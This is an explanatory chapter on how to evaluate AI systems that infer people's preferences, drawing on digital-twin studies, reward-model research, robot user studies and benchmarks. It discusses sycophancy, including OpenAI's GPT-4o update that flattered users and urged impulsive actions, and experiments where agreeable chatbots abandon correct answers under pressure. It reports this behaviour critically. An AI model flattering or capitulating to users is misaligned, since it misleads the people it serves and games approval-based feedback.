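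Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. The best possible predictor always predicts the usual answer and is right 90 percent of the time. Her own answers match across two sittings if she gives the usual answer both times (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or the unusual one both times (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), for a total of 82 percent. This is lower than the predictor's accuracy because her answer can vary in both sittings, while the prediction stays the same. Dividing the predictor's accuracy by her rate of agreement gives 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10, so a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the system has more information about her preferences than she does.

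The same reasoning works with more than two answers. If the usual answer has probability p, the chance of agreement, A, is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. That sum is at least p² and at most p, so

A ≤ p ≤ √A

With 82 percent agreement, the ceiling is somewhere between 82 and 91 percent. This assumes that the person's views stay the same between sittings and that she doesn't remember her first answers. Remembering them would make her look more consistent than she is.

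In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of consistency in 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, and the participants then answered surveys and played games for money. They repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. A language model received each person's interview, survey answers or both, and predicted answers it had not seen.

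The 2024 version became known for the claim that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as people's own repeated answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. A 2026 revision uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and puts the raw figures first:

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on 150 survey questions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
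| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92 percent. But the inequality above allows a ceiling as high as 89 percent, in which case the simulations reached only 82 percent of it. The ratio also makes weak predictors look better than they are. Always naming the most common answer scores 75 percent on this scale, even though it requires no knowledge of the individual. The simulations covered about two thirds of the distance from that baseline to people's own consistency, which is a more informative figure.

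The score also depends on which sitting the predictions are compared with. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against the second sitting, the best simulation's score fell from 72.8 to 70.7 percent, while the demographic simulation's barely changed. The best simulation had been given other answers from the first sitting, so it may have picked up moods or readings of the questions specific to that day. An evaluator interested in lasting preferences should therefore use the lower figure.

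### New questions, new people and new situations

A held-out test only shows that a system can generalise to the kind of thing the evaluator held out. The simplest version withholds some of a person's answers and reveals the rest, which may include answers to very similar questions. In the study by Park and colleagues, a simulation predicting someone's view of premarital sex had access to her answer to the same question about young teenagers. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated an interview question, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and predicting those answers tests reading more than inference.

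Testing on new people gives the system a different advantage, because it can learn how others answered the same question. Park and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers, which raised its accuracy on people it had not seen from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. The trained model still needed more than demographic details about each person, since its accuracy with those alone was 62.2 percent. Similarly, a film recommender can use thousands of viewers' ratings of a film to predict whether a new viewer will like it, but it has no such ratings for a newly released film.

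Choices in new situations are harder to predict. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions and built a "digital twin" of each person, a language model prompted with that person's answers. The twins scored 71.7 percent on withheld questions, with partial credit for near misses. People scored 81.7 percent at matching their own earlier answers when asked again. Random guessing scored 59.2 percent, which is 72 percent of people's score. Toubia and colleagues did not compare the twins with a model that had no information about the individual.

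Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited back participants from the same pool for 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing news, and gave the twins the same questions.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
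| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to the 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins beat random answers by about 12 percentage points, much as they had in the earlier study. But a model with no information about the person achieved 88 percent of that gain by predicting how people in general answer such questions.

The correlation shows this more clearly than the accuracy does. For each question, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. Park and colleagues (2024) calculated a correlation across all of one person's answers. This usually gives a much higher number, so *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates the two. If nearly everyone hates spills and few people care about the colour of the cup, a system that gives every user the same two ratings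 will match each person's pattern well, but its ratings won't show who minds spills more than others do.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) argue for separating accuracy about a group from accuracy about individuals. If perfect predictions are shuffled among the participants, the average and the spread remain exactly right, but the predictions no longer provide information about any particular person. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K data, they found that digital twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average. Accurate averages may be enough for a pollster, but a robot working for one person needs to predict that person's choices.

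The results from Park and colleagues are more encouraging. Their best simulations agreed with the person they represented 73 percent of the time and with a generic simulation only 64 percent of the time. The newer model may explain part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results. The test may also explain part of it, because the withheld questions came from the same survey as many of the answers the model was given.

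The advantage disappeared when the participants played for money, in tasks that included splitting five dollars with a stranger and deciding how much to put into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of the richest simulations differed from people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the tasks, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. So hours of talk and hundreds of survey answers helped predict what people would say, but not what they would do with money. For preference inference, predicting what people will do is often more important.

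### "It predicts my choices, so it knows what I want"

This is a natural argument, and it is better than it may look so far. If a system keeps predicting what someone will pick, coincidence is a poor explanation. Spelled out, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The system predicts my held-out choices about as well as anything could.
2. It can do so because of what it has learned about me.
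3. My choices show what I want.
4. What it has learned will still hold in the situations where it acts for me.

The noise ceiling tests the first premise. The second premise fails for the twins that Peng and colleagues tested, though this isn't always a serious problem. If a robot learns entirely from other people to avoid scalding anyone, it has still learned something I want. The fourth premise fails for the robot with w = 10, which predicts routes in Kitchen 1 as accurately as possible but takes the wrong route in Kitchen 2.

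The third premise is the hardest to check because it can be false even when every prediction is right. Suppose a chair used to block route D in Kitchen 2, so the user got used to carrying her coffee along E. The chair is gone now, but she still takes E nearly every day out of habit. A system that assumes she chose E deliberately will conclude that w is above 3.5. It will then predict her route almost perfectly, and each correct prediction will make it more confident in the wrong weight. Measured by her actual preference, she and the robot both lose one unit on every trip.

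When people make mistakes, a system can also predict their choices badly despite having correctly inferred what they wanted. Toubia and colleagues asked participants about a flu that had a 10 percent chance of killing those who caught it, and a vaccine that prevented it but carried a 5 percent chance of death. About 45 percent of the participants refused the vaccine, while only 4 percent of their digital twins did. In another task, the twins always picked the option with the better odds, while people did so only about 30 percent of the time. If the participants wanted to survive and to win, the twins had correctly inferred their goals and lost accuracy because they didn't copy the errors.

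These may not have been errors. Someone who refuses the vaccine may have miscalculated, or may care about the difference between dying of a disease and dying of something she agreed to. She would make the same choice either way. The money games raise the same question. Park and colleagues call their simulations "hyper-rational" because on average they favored the highest-earning choice more than people did. But a participant who gives away two of her five dollars may do so because she likes being fair. If so, a simulation that keeps the money has missed a preference rather than a mistake.

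More held-out data can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a user who picks what she likes most makes the same choices as a user with the opposite preferences who picks what she likes least. The two explanations therefore have identical accuracy and log loss on every possible test set.

Temptation is different again, because the person herself can object to the choice. Suppose someone eats the biscuits on the kitchen table on nine evenings out of ten, and each morning asks her partner to hide them. A system that sees only the evenings can predict her behaviour then very well. With β = 1, the formula assigns biscuits a utility 2.2 units higher for her than no biscuits. But her morning request is also a choice, and the system could learn to predict it too if it saw the mornings. It would then have two accurate predictions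 that support opposite actions, and it could not use their accuracy to decide which one to act on.

The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. The engagement-based ranking could have predicted every click and reply correctly and still chosen political tweets that users didn't prefer.

What people say they want is not necessarily more reliable evidence than what they do. The email writers in the study by Lai and colleagues misjudged their own reasons, and people can also say what sounds respectable. Held-out choices seem to be good evidence of what a person wants when she has thought about the decision, can see the alternatives, and doesn't later wish that someone had stopped her. Predictive accuracy alone doesn't show whether these conditions hold, but an evaluator can check some of them by recording the options and asking people afterwards about a sample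 of their choices.

### Whether better prediction leads to better behaviour

In some cases, a system that predicts choices better also behaves better. Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the dollar payoffs of a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons between short stretches of driving. On held-out comparisons, a model based on the usual assumption that people add up rewards had a log loss of 0.62. The researchers' own model, based on how far the driving fell short of the best available, had a log loss of 0.57. The first model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54 percent and the second about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

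The gap in accuracy is small, but it affected behaviour, mostly when data were scarce. When Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from batches of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the better predictor led to near-optimal driving more often. With a few hundred comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the better predictor usually did slightly better. This evidence comes from one game and one pair of models, and the participants were working towards payoffs they had been taught.

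The same work also explains how two reward functions can predict choices equally well but lead to opposite behaviour. If a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal, its best plan is to get there quickly. If two points are added to every step, the robot earns a point each time, and its best plan is to avoid the goal for ever. But if people compare stretches of equal length by adding up the rewards, the change raises both totals by the same amount. Every predicted comparison stays the same, and so do held-out accuracy and log loss.

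With language models, the link between prediction and behaviour can be very weak. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied reward models, which score text according to what a user is likely to prefer. Retraining a large model for each user is expensive, so they used the reward model to steer a shared language model as it writes. At each step, the language model generates several candidates for the next word, and the system picks one by combining the two models' scores. This is difficult because the reward model learned to rank finished texts but now has to score unfinished ones.

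Rezk and colleagues built a test from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave them. The reward model had to rank the real title above the title of a similar abstract by somebody else. Then the steered system wrote its own title, and they measured how many words it shared with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are results for the largest language model, with seven billion parameters:

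| Method | Ranking accuracy | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 45.5 |
| Personalised reward model (LoRE) | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| One reward model for all users | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| A variant of the same | 84.7% | 38.9 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt, no reward model | – | 48.9 |

A gap of almost 20 points in ranking accuracy made no difference to the titles, and two reward models with nearly equal accuracy produced very different ones. Across all the methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and word overlap was slightly negative (−0.11). Using the reward models to evaluate their own steered titles would have hidden the problem, because the model shared by all users rated its steered titles above unsteered ones in 99.9 percent of cases.

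Rezk and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy is broken as a way of choosing reward models, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The best steering improved word overlap by only half a point over no steering, so the reward models may have had too little useful influence for their accuracy to matter. They did not test systems that train on the reward or that generate many drafts and keep the best, and either could give a different result. The ranking task also seems to be a poor measure of personal taste. The rejected title belongs to another abstract, so a model can often identify it by checking whether it fits the abstract at hand. That would explain why a reward model with no information about the user did so well. Word overlap is also a rough measure of quality, because a researcher might be happy with a title that shares few words with the one she used.

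On a different dataset, with preferences about summaries, LoRE ranked 82.6 percent of held-out pairs correctly. The combined score that steers the writing ranked 81 percent of them correctly, so on this dataset LoRE could still predict preferences when it was used to steer writing instead of to score finished texts, while most of the other methods lost that ability.

The delivery game and the title test used what they had learned about rewards differently. Knox and colleagues could calculate the best behaviour for each learned reward function because the delivery game's grid had only 100 cells. In the title test, the reward model was one of several influences on each word. An evaluator can therefore give some weight to prediction scores when the system will fully optimise the reward function it learned, provided the held-out choices cover the behaviour it might settle on. When the reward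 model only partly influences another system, the evaluator has to examine that system's output.

### A ranking test for whole courses of behaviour

EPIC and STARC both require the true reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that needs only a person's ranking of some examples of behaviour. They call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a trajectory being one complete course of behaviour such as a single drive. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

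σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

In one example, a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe drive and a 10 percent chance of a crash, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. The reward function ranks the options as safe drive, gamble, parked, crash, but most people would rather stay parked than take the gamble. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

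The example also shows a weakness of the coefficient, which counts every pair equally. The one pair in the wrong order here means the car would accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash to avoid staying parked. A reward function that misordered two nearly identical safe drives could get the same score. Regret would separate the two cases, but calculating it requires knowing how much worse one option is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

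Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing examples of very different kinds of behaviour, since a reward function can look fine on ordinary drives and go wrong elsewhere. The examples should also start from the same situation, because otherwise harmless shaping bonuses can change how they rank. In their test environment, a four-by-four grid where an agent looks for food and water, scores from 12 well-chosen trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, so the ranking can be short enough for a person to complete. A household robot would probably need more examples.

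Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience tested the coefficient. They repeatedly chose between two reward functions, trying to match the preferences of a "domain expert" who had ranked 12 trajectories. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranking, 93 percent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 percent when a chart of the rankings was added. They also rated the task as less work when they had the coefficient.

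However, Muslimani and colleagues didn't ask an expert for the ranking. They generated it from the task's own score, the number of steps for which the agent wasn't hungry. The ranking was therefore consistent and correct by definition, and they used the same score to decide which reward function was better. The study shows that engineers can use the coefficient to choose between reward functions, but not how well it works with a ranking from a person, who may contradict herself or change her mind. An evaluator who uses a person's ranking should ask for it twice, some days apart, because the coefficient also has a noise ceiling. If the two rankings agree only at 0.7, a reward function that scores 0.67 may be doing about as well as the evaluator can detect.

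## Asking users whether they are satisfied

An evaluator can ask people whether they like what the system did, as Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues asked their real participants. A rating takes seconds to collect, but it is hard to tell what it measures.

### What the questions ask

On an agreement scale, participants rate each statement with a number between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Researchers usually average the answers to several related statements. They may also ask participants to choose between two systems or rank several. Commercial products often offer only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

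Two robot studies show how much the wording varies. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 14 people taught a robot arm how to hand them objects and a small social robot how to gesture, by ranking three movements at a time. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), ten people taught an arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a hot pan, either by typing remarks about a movement or by picking the better of two.

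| Item | Study | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you satisfied with the final trajectory?" | Yang and colleagues | Result |
| "How fast does the robot adapt to your feedback?" | Yang and colleagues | Speed of adaptation |
| "Did you notice the robot learning or adapting to your behavior?" | Yang and colleagues | Visible adaptation |
| "The robot's behavior has changed over time because of my interaction with it" | Dennler and colleagues | Visible adaptation |
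| "Teaching the robot does not require a lot of mental effort" | Dennler and colleagues | Effort |
| "… easy to get the robot to do what I want" | Dennler and colleagues | Control |
| "Overall, which method do you prefer?" | Yang and colleagues | Everything at once |

Only the first item is about the result alone, and even it doesn't measure whether a better result was available. Suppose the coffee robot's user gives a thumbs-up to any trip that costs her 8 or less. In Kitchen 1 she approves of route C, which costs 8, although B would have cost 7. In Kitchen 2 she gives D a thumbs-down because it costs 9, although D is the best route available. Her rating shows whether the trip met her expectations, not how it compared with the other routes, which is what regret measures.

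Yang and colleagues may have run into the second problem. Some participants were satisfied after a few corrections, while others took many more. The researchers suspect that their 32 stored movements didn't include the one some people wanted. If so, even the best inference couldn't have satisfied those people.

Asking her to choose between D and E would give the right answer in Kitchen 2, but a single overall choice can depend on several qualities. Of the ten participants who taught the spoon robot, eight found typed remarks satisfactory for adaptability, and three found comparisons satisfactory. For convenience, the counts were six for typed remarks and eight for comparisons. "Which do you prefer?" combines adaptability and convenience, so the evaluator can't tell how much of the answer is about what the robot learned.

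### "The robot adapted to me"

A robot can adapt to a user and still get her preference wrong. Suppose the coffee robot starts with w = 1 and carries the cup over the laptop in Kitchen 1, so she shoves it. It overreacts and raises w to 10. From then on it correctly takes B in Kitchen 1, but it takes the long way round in Kitchen 2, where it used to take the right route. If the evaluator asks her whether the robot's behaviour has changed because of her, she has to agree strongly. She would also have to give it the highest score for how quickly it changed. A robot that had w = 3 from the start would get the lowest possible score on both items, because it never needed to change.

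Dennler and colleagues published enough numbers to check whether something like this happens in practice. They compared three ways of choosing which movements to show. The first picks the options whose ranking would be most informative, the second moves towards options like those the user has ranked highly, and the third, their own, combines the two. The simulation columns below are averages over 30 rankings by simulated users with eight features. This is the simulated setting closest to the real robots, which had four and six features.

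| Method | Cosine (simulated) | Regret (simulated) | Quality of options shown (simulated) | "It adapted", 0–8 (real users) | Overall rank, 0–2 (real users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative | 0.848 | 0.331 | −0.001 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
| Near earlier favourites | 0.834 | 0.479 | 0.688 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| Combined | 0.828 | 0.393 | 0.746 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

The most informative method learned the simulated preferences slightly better than the others, and real users gave it the lowest score for adaptation. Their scores follow the quality of the options they saw while teaching, so the adaptation score is poor evidence about which method inferred the most. (With 16 or 32 features the combined method was also the most accurate, so it may well be the better choice for other reasons.)

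Participants answered the four adaptation statements consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to related items move together, was 0.97 out of a possible 1. However, a high alpha doesn't show that participants understood the statements as the evaluator intended.

### Order, novelty and good manners

Ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the inference. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to put a soft toy in its place, and pressed one key for praise and another for criticism. Each person rated two robots that differed only in the face on a screen. One face had big, low-set eyes and the other had small, high-set ones. For each robot, participants saw two successes and two failures, drawn at random from the same 12 recordings.

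Participants gave the robot they saw first an average rating of 3.86 out of 5 and the second 3.35. Ratings varied widely, and Eggers and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, so it could be due to chance. A real difference of half a point would matter, because the combined method in the previous table beat the next-best method on adaptation by about the same amount, on a longer scale.

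The usual remedy is to have half the participants start with each system. If the second system always loses half a point, each one then loses a quarter of a point on average and the comparison stays fair. However, this doesn't help if people use the first robot as the yardstick for the second, which is what Eggers and colleagues suspect. Their cuteness ratings fit that explanation:

| | Cute face | Plain face | Gap |
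|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 3.71 | 3.14 | 0.57 |
| Seen second | 4.29 | 2.43 | 1.86 |

The gap averaged over both orders is 1.21, about twice what people reported when they had seen only one robot, and a user at home will usually have only one.

A system's manner and appearance may also affect how users rate it. The cute robot got 2.65 times as much praise as criticism and the plain one 1.71 times as much, for the same quality of work. This difference missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.061), although the paper's conclusion describes it as a statistical effect. Several participants encouraged both robots, and one remarked that the robot was trying his best. Eggers and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 17 percent of people kept praising a program that was playing Tetris terribly. If a system learns from praise, this kindness distorts what it infers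 about users' wishes as well as the evaluation of those inferences.

The effect of novelty on ratings is harder to isolate. Yang and colleagues asked participants to rate the robot's best movement after every five rounds of teaching. When participants taught with typed remarks, the average rating fell between the fifth and tenth rounds, although the robot had twice as much evidence by the tenth. The researchers suggest that people may have been more lenient early on, or that the first average was too high by chance because there were only ten participants. A fading novelty effect would produce the same drop, and separating these explanations would require repeated ratings over days or weeks.

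People may also want to please the experimenter. In the study by Dennler and colleagues, an experimenter greeted each participant, and a participant who wanted to help could raise the robot's score by agreeing with any of the adaptation statements. This bias should inflate the scores of all three methods about equally, as long as participants can't guess which one the researchers invented. It is a bigger problem when a study tests only one robot and reports its score, such as 4.5 out of 5.

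### Five thousand rated conversations

Unlike laboratory participants, users of a released product can ignore a request for a rating. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of conversations between Alexa users in the United States and an assistant for cooking and household repairs. Users rated just over 5,000 of about 30,000 conversations when the assistant invited them to. The average rating was 3.44 out of 5, with clusters at 1 and 5, so the people who responded seem to have been mostly those who were very pleased or annoyed.

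Ferreira and colleagues then looked for behaviour that correlates with good ratings. They tested 39 features, including how many words people used, how long they took to reply and how far they got in the task. Progress through the task had the strongest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.26, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the ranks. An evaluator therefore can't replace the ratings with any one of these features.

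Three outside annotators read the transcripts of 100 conversations that users had rated and scored them from the user's point of view. After the researchers grouped the scores into positive (3 to 5) and negative (1 or 2), the annotators agreed with one another 80 percent of the time, but with the users only 61 percent of the time. Calling every conversation positive would have matched the users 60 percent of the time, because the sample had 20 conversations at each of the five rating levels.

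Ferreira and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the annotators' stricter standards, but strictness wouldn't explain it. If the annotators had marked every conversation a full point lower than the user did, the two would still have agreed on 80 of the 100, so they must have disagreed about which conversations went well. The difference in averages is also smaller than reported. The paper gives 2.7 for the annotators and 3.4 for the users, but a sample with 20 conversations at each level must have a user average of 3.0, which makes the gap 0.3. The 3.4 appears to be the average for all the rated conversations.

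The users may have known something that wasn't in the transcript, such as whether they had wanted to cook or were only browsing, or their ratings may have been noisy. No user rated the same conversation twice, so the ratings' noise ceiling is unknown and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

There is some evidence that part of the disagreement reflects differences between individual users. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which 90 people planned meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with an AI assistant and rated each reply from 1 to 5. Language models with no information about the person predicted 6,474 of these ratings poorly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.21. The correlation rose to 0.36 when a model received notes on the same person's ratings in other kinds of task, including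 what had separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5 for that person.

However, reusing the score from the nearest match in the person's own history already gave a correlation of 0.33. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning how generously someone rates rather than what she wants. The notes helped more with identifying replies that left people dissatisfied. Wang and colleagues use their predictor to compare new assistants without asking anyone. They describe this as a way to screen candidates before a study with people, and it should be used only for that because the correlation is just 0.36.

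### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

During training, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, it also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used it.

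Automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, staff who talk to each new model at length before release. They said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the company was changing the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version.

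The company used the same kind of click to train the model and to test it, so a tendency to flatter could be rewarded in training and then pass the test. The account gives no figures for how strongly users preferred the update, and some of them may really have wanted the praise. But a click right after an answer can record only the user's immediate reaction. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

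In the later account, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, adding tests for sycophancy and a trial phase for volunteers, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. The expert testers, like the users, were reporting how the model felt to them, but they had a written standard in mind, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

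### How people rate agreement

Controlled experiments support part of this account. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Those who got the affirming chatbot came away surer that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

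In the 2025 version of their work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues also found that people rated the affirming chatbot's quality 9 percent higher, both in these conversations and in an experiment with imagined conflicts, and were more willing to use it again. This is a problem for the promise to measure long-term satisfaction, since coming back is one of the obvious signs of it. Warmth doesn't seem to explain the preference, because it held up when the researchers accounted for whether the replies sounded friendly or machine-like.

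*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one language model. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first, two were told to be mildly or extremely agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was correct at the end 82 percent of the time, the uninstructed one 60 percent and the extremely agreeable one 9 percent. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 with the objective version and 4.41 with the uninstructed one.

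The extremely agreeable version did not score significantly higher than the uninstructed one. So participants gave the most reliable assistant lower ratings, and their ratings didn't distinguish an ordinary assistant from one that gives up nearly every correct answer under pressure. They were discussing opinions, though, so there was little for the assistant to get factually wrong. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed agreement and tone together, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

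More flattery does not always earn more approval. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people written descriptions of conflicts, with replies at five levels from critical through neutral and supportive to flattering. Trust and perceived competence rose up to the neutral or supportive level, then fell when the reply became flattering. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for the most flattering replies.

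These results are more consistent than they first appear. In the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with a reply that took the other side, while Yu and Rau included replies effusive enough for people to see through. Users seem to mark down criticism and obvious flattery, but subtler agreement can escape their notice. An evaluator who relies on ratings will therefore miss all but the obvious flattery.

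Someone describing a quarrel may want comfort, or may want to know whether she owes an apology. She would probably rate an affirming reply highly if she wanted comfort, but also if she wanted the truth and didn't realise she hadn't got it. More specific questions help a little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), for example, has separate items for trust, objectivity, quality and willingness to return, but a person can only rate how objective an answer seemed.

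### What only the user knows

Evaluators still need to ask users whether they are satisfied, because a user has evidence about her wishes that nobody else has. She knows that the laptop on the table is an old one she was about to throw away, which an annotator with a perfect recording of the kitchen would not know. The annotators and the generic language models performed poorly, which is a reason to keep asking her. Complaints are particularly useful. Even after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, though the low marks for the objective assistant show that the problem isn't always the inference.

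Some wishes are also about the experience itself, and then the user's report is close to what the evaluator wants to measure. Dennler and colleagues cite research on robots that feed people with impaired mobility, whose users can feel a loss of agency when the robot is fully autonomous. Such a robot might predict every mouthful correctly, and get full marks on a test that scores only the choice of food, but still fail a user who wants to decide when the spoon comes. If she says that she doesn't feel in control, the evaluator has no better source to check her report against.

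Open questions can also reveal wishes that no feature represents. For example, the coffee robot's user might complain about the motor noise near a sleeping child, even if the robot has zero regret in both kitchens.

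## Checking whether the task was done

Evaluators could check the coffee robot's work with a camera that shows whether the cup on the table is full and the laptop is dry. In a robot simulator, they compare where the objects ended up with where they should be. For code, they run tests. For customer service, many use τ-bench, a set of 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks in which an assistant changes orders and bookings for a customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that the final state of the database has to match the one correct outcome exactly, and the assistant's replies have to contain all the information the task calls for. When a program can't check the answer, as with financial advice, evaluators mark it against a list of points written by experts.

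The benchmark's designer usually writes the end condition and may leave out something the user cares about. In Kitchen 1, the robot with w = 1.9 takes route C and holds the cup over the laptop for a second. The end condition only detects spills, so the trip counts as a success if nothing spills, even though the user wanted route B because she didn't want to take that risk.

### Supplying the true goal

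When every reasonable action works, a system can succeed even if its inference is wrong. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to its inference. For example, a robot that correctly infers that w = 3 and chooses B may still drop the cup because its gripper is worn.

An evaluator can separate bad inference from bad execution by running the same system again with the true goal supplied. Any failures that remain can't be due to the inference. Suppose a user wants a particular mug each morning, and the task counts as done when that mug reaches the table unbroken. Two robots have to infer from her past choices which mug she wants.

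| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right mug | 80% | 96% |
| Delivers the mug it picked | 90% | 75% |
| Success with its own inference | 72% | 72% |
| Success with the true goal supplied | 90% | 75% |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points |

Both robots have the same task success, but the first needs better inference and the second needs a better gripper.

More generally, let q be the share of trips on which the inference is right, e the success rate with the right goal, and s the success rate with a wrong one. The system succeeds on q·e + (1 − q)·s of trips by itself and on e of trips with the goal supplied, so

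gap = (1 − q)(e − s)

In the table, s is zero because the wrong mug never counts as success. If the evaluator accepts any mug, s rises to e and the gap disappears, although the first robot still picks the wrong mug one morning in five. A gap of zero can therefore mean either that the inference is right or that a wrong inference doesn't lower the score. To distinguish the two, the evaluator can measure s in a third run by deliberately supplying a wrong goal.

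For this control, the evaluator must know the goal and run many trials. With 100 trips per condition, the standard error of the gap is about six points, so the second robot's gap would be indistinguishable from zero. The system must also be able to use the goal in the form the evaluator supplies. For example, a language model told that w = 3 might behave worse than one relying on its own vague idea of what the user minds.

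### Robots that do the job their own way

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores whether a simulated robot arm completed the task separately from whether it followed the person's preference. Each of its 312 tasks is a job, such as putting a mug on the table, with or without a preference. Some preferences are about movement, such as keeping away from part of the table, and others are about skill, such as turning the mug's handle outward. A third kind comes from a user profile and affects which object or place the robot should choose. For example, a user who likes to protect table surfaces wants the mug on a coaster.

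The success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the job. Preference satisfaction (SA) over N episodes is

SA = (1/N) Σ Iₙ · dₙ

where Iₙ is 1 if the robot completed the job in episode n and 0 if it didn't, and dₙ is a label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well it met the preference. Suppose a robot completes three jobs out of four, with labels of 1, 1/4 and 1/4. Its SR is 75 percent and its SA is 37.5 percent. A robot that respects the preference but drops the mug gets nothing for that episode.

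The best of six existing robot models, π0.5, had these scores before any training on the preferences:

| Preference | SR | SA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Movement | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% |

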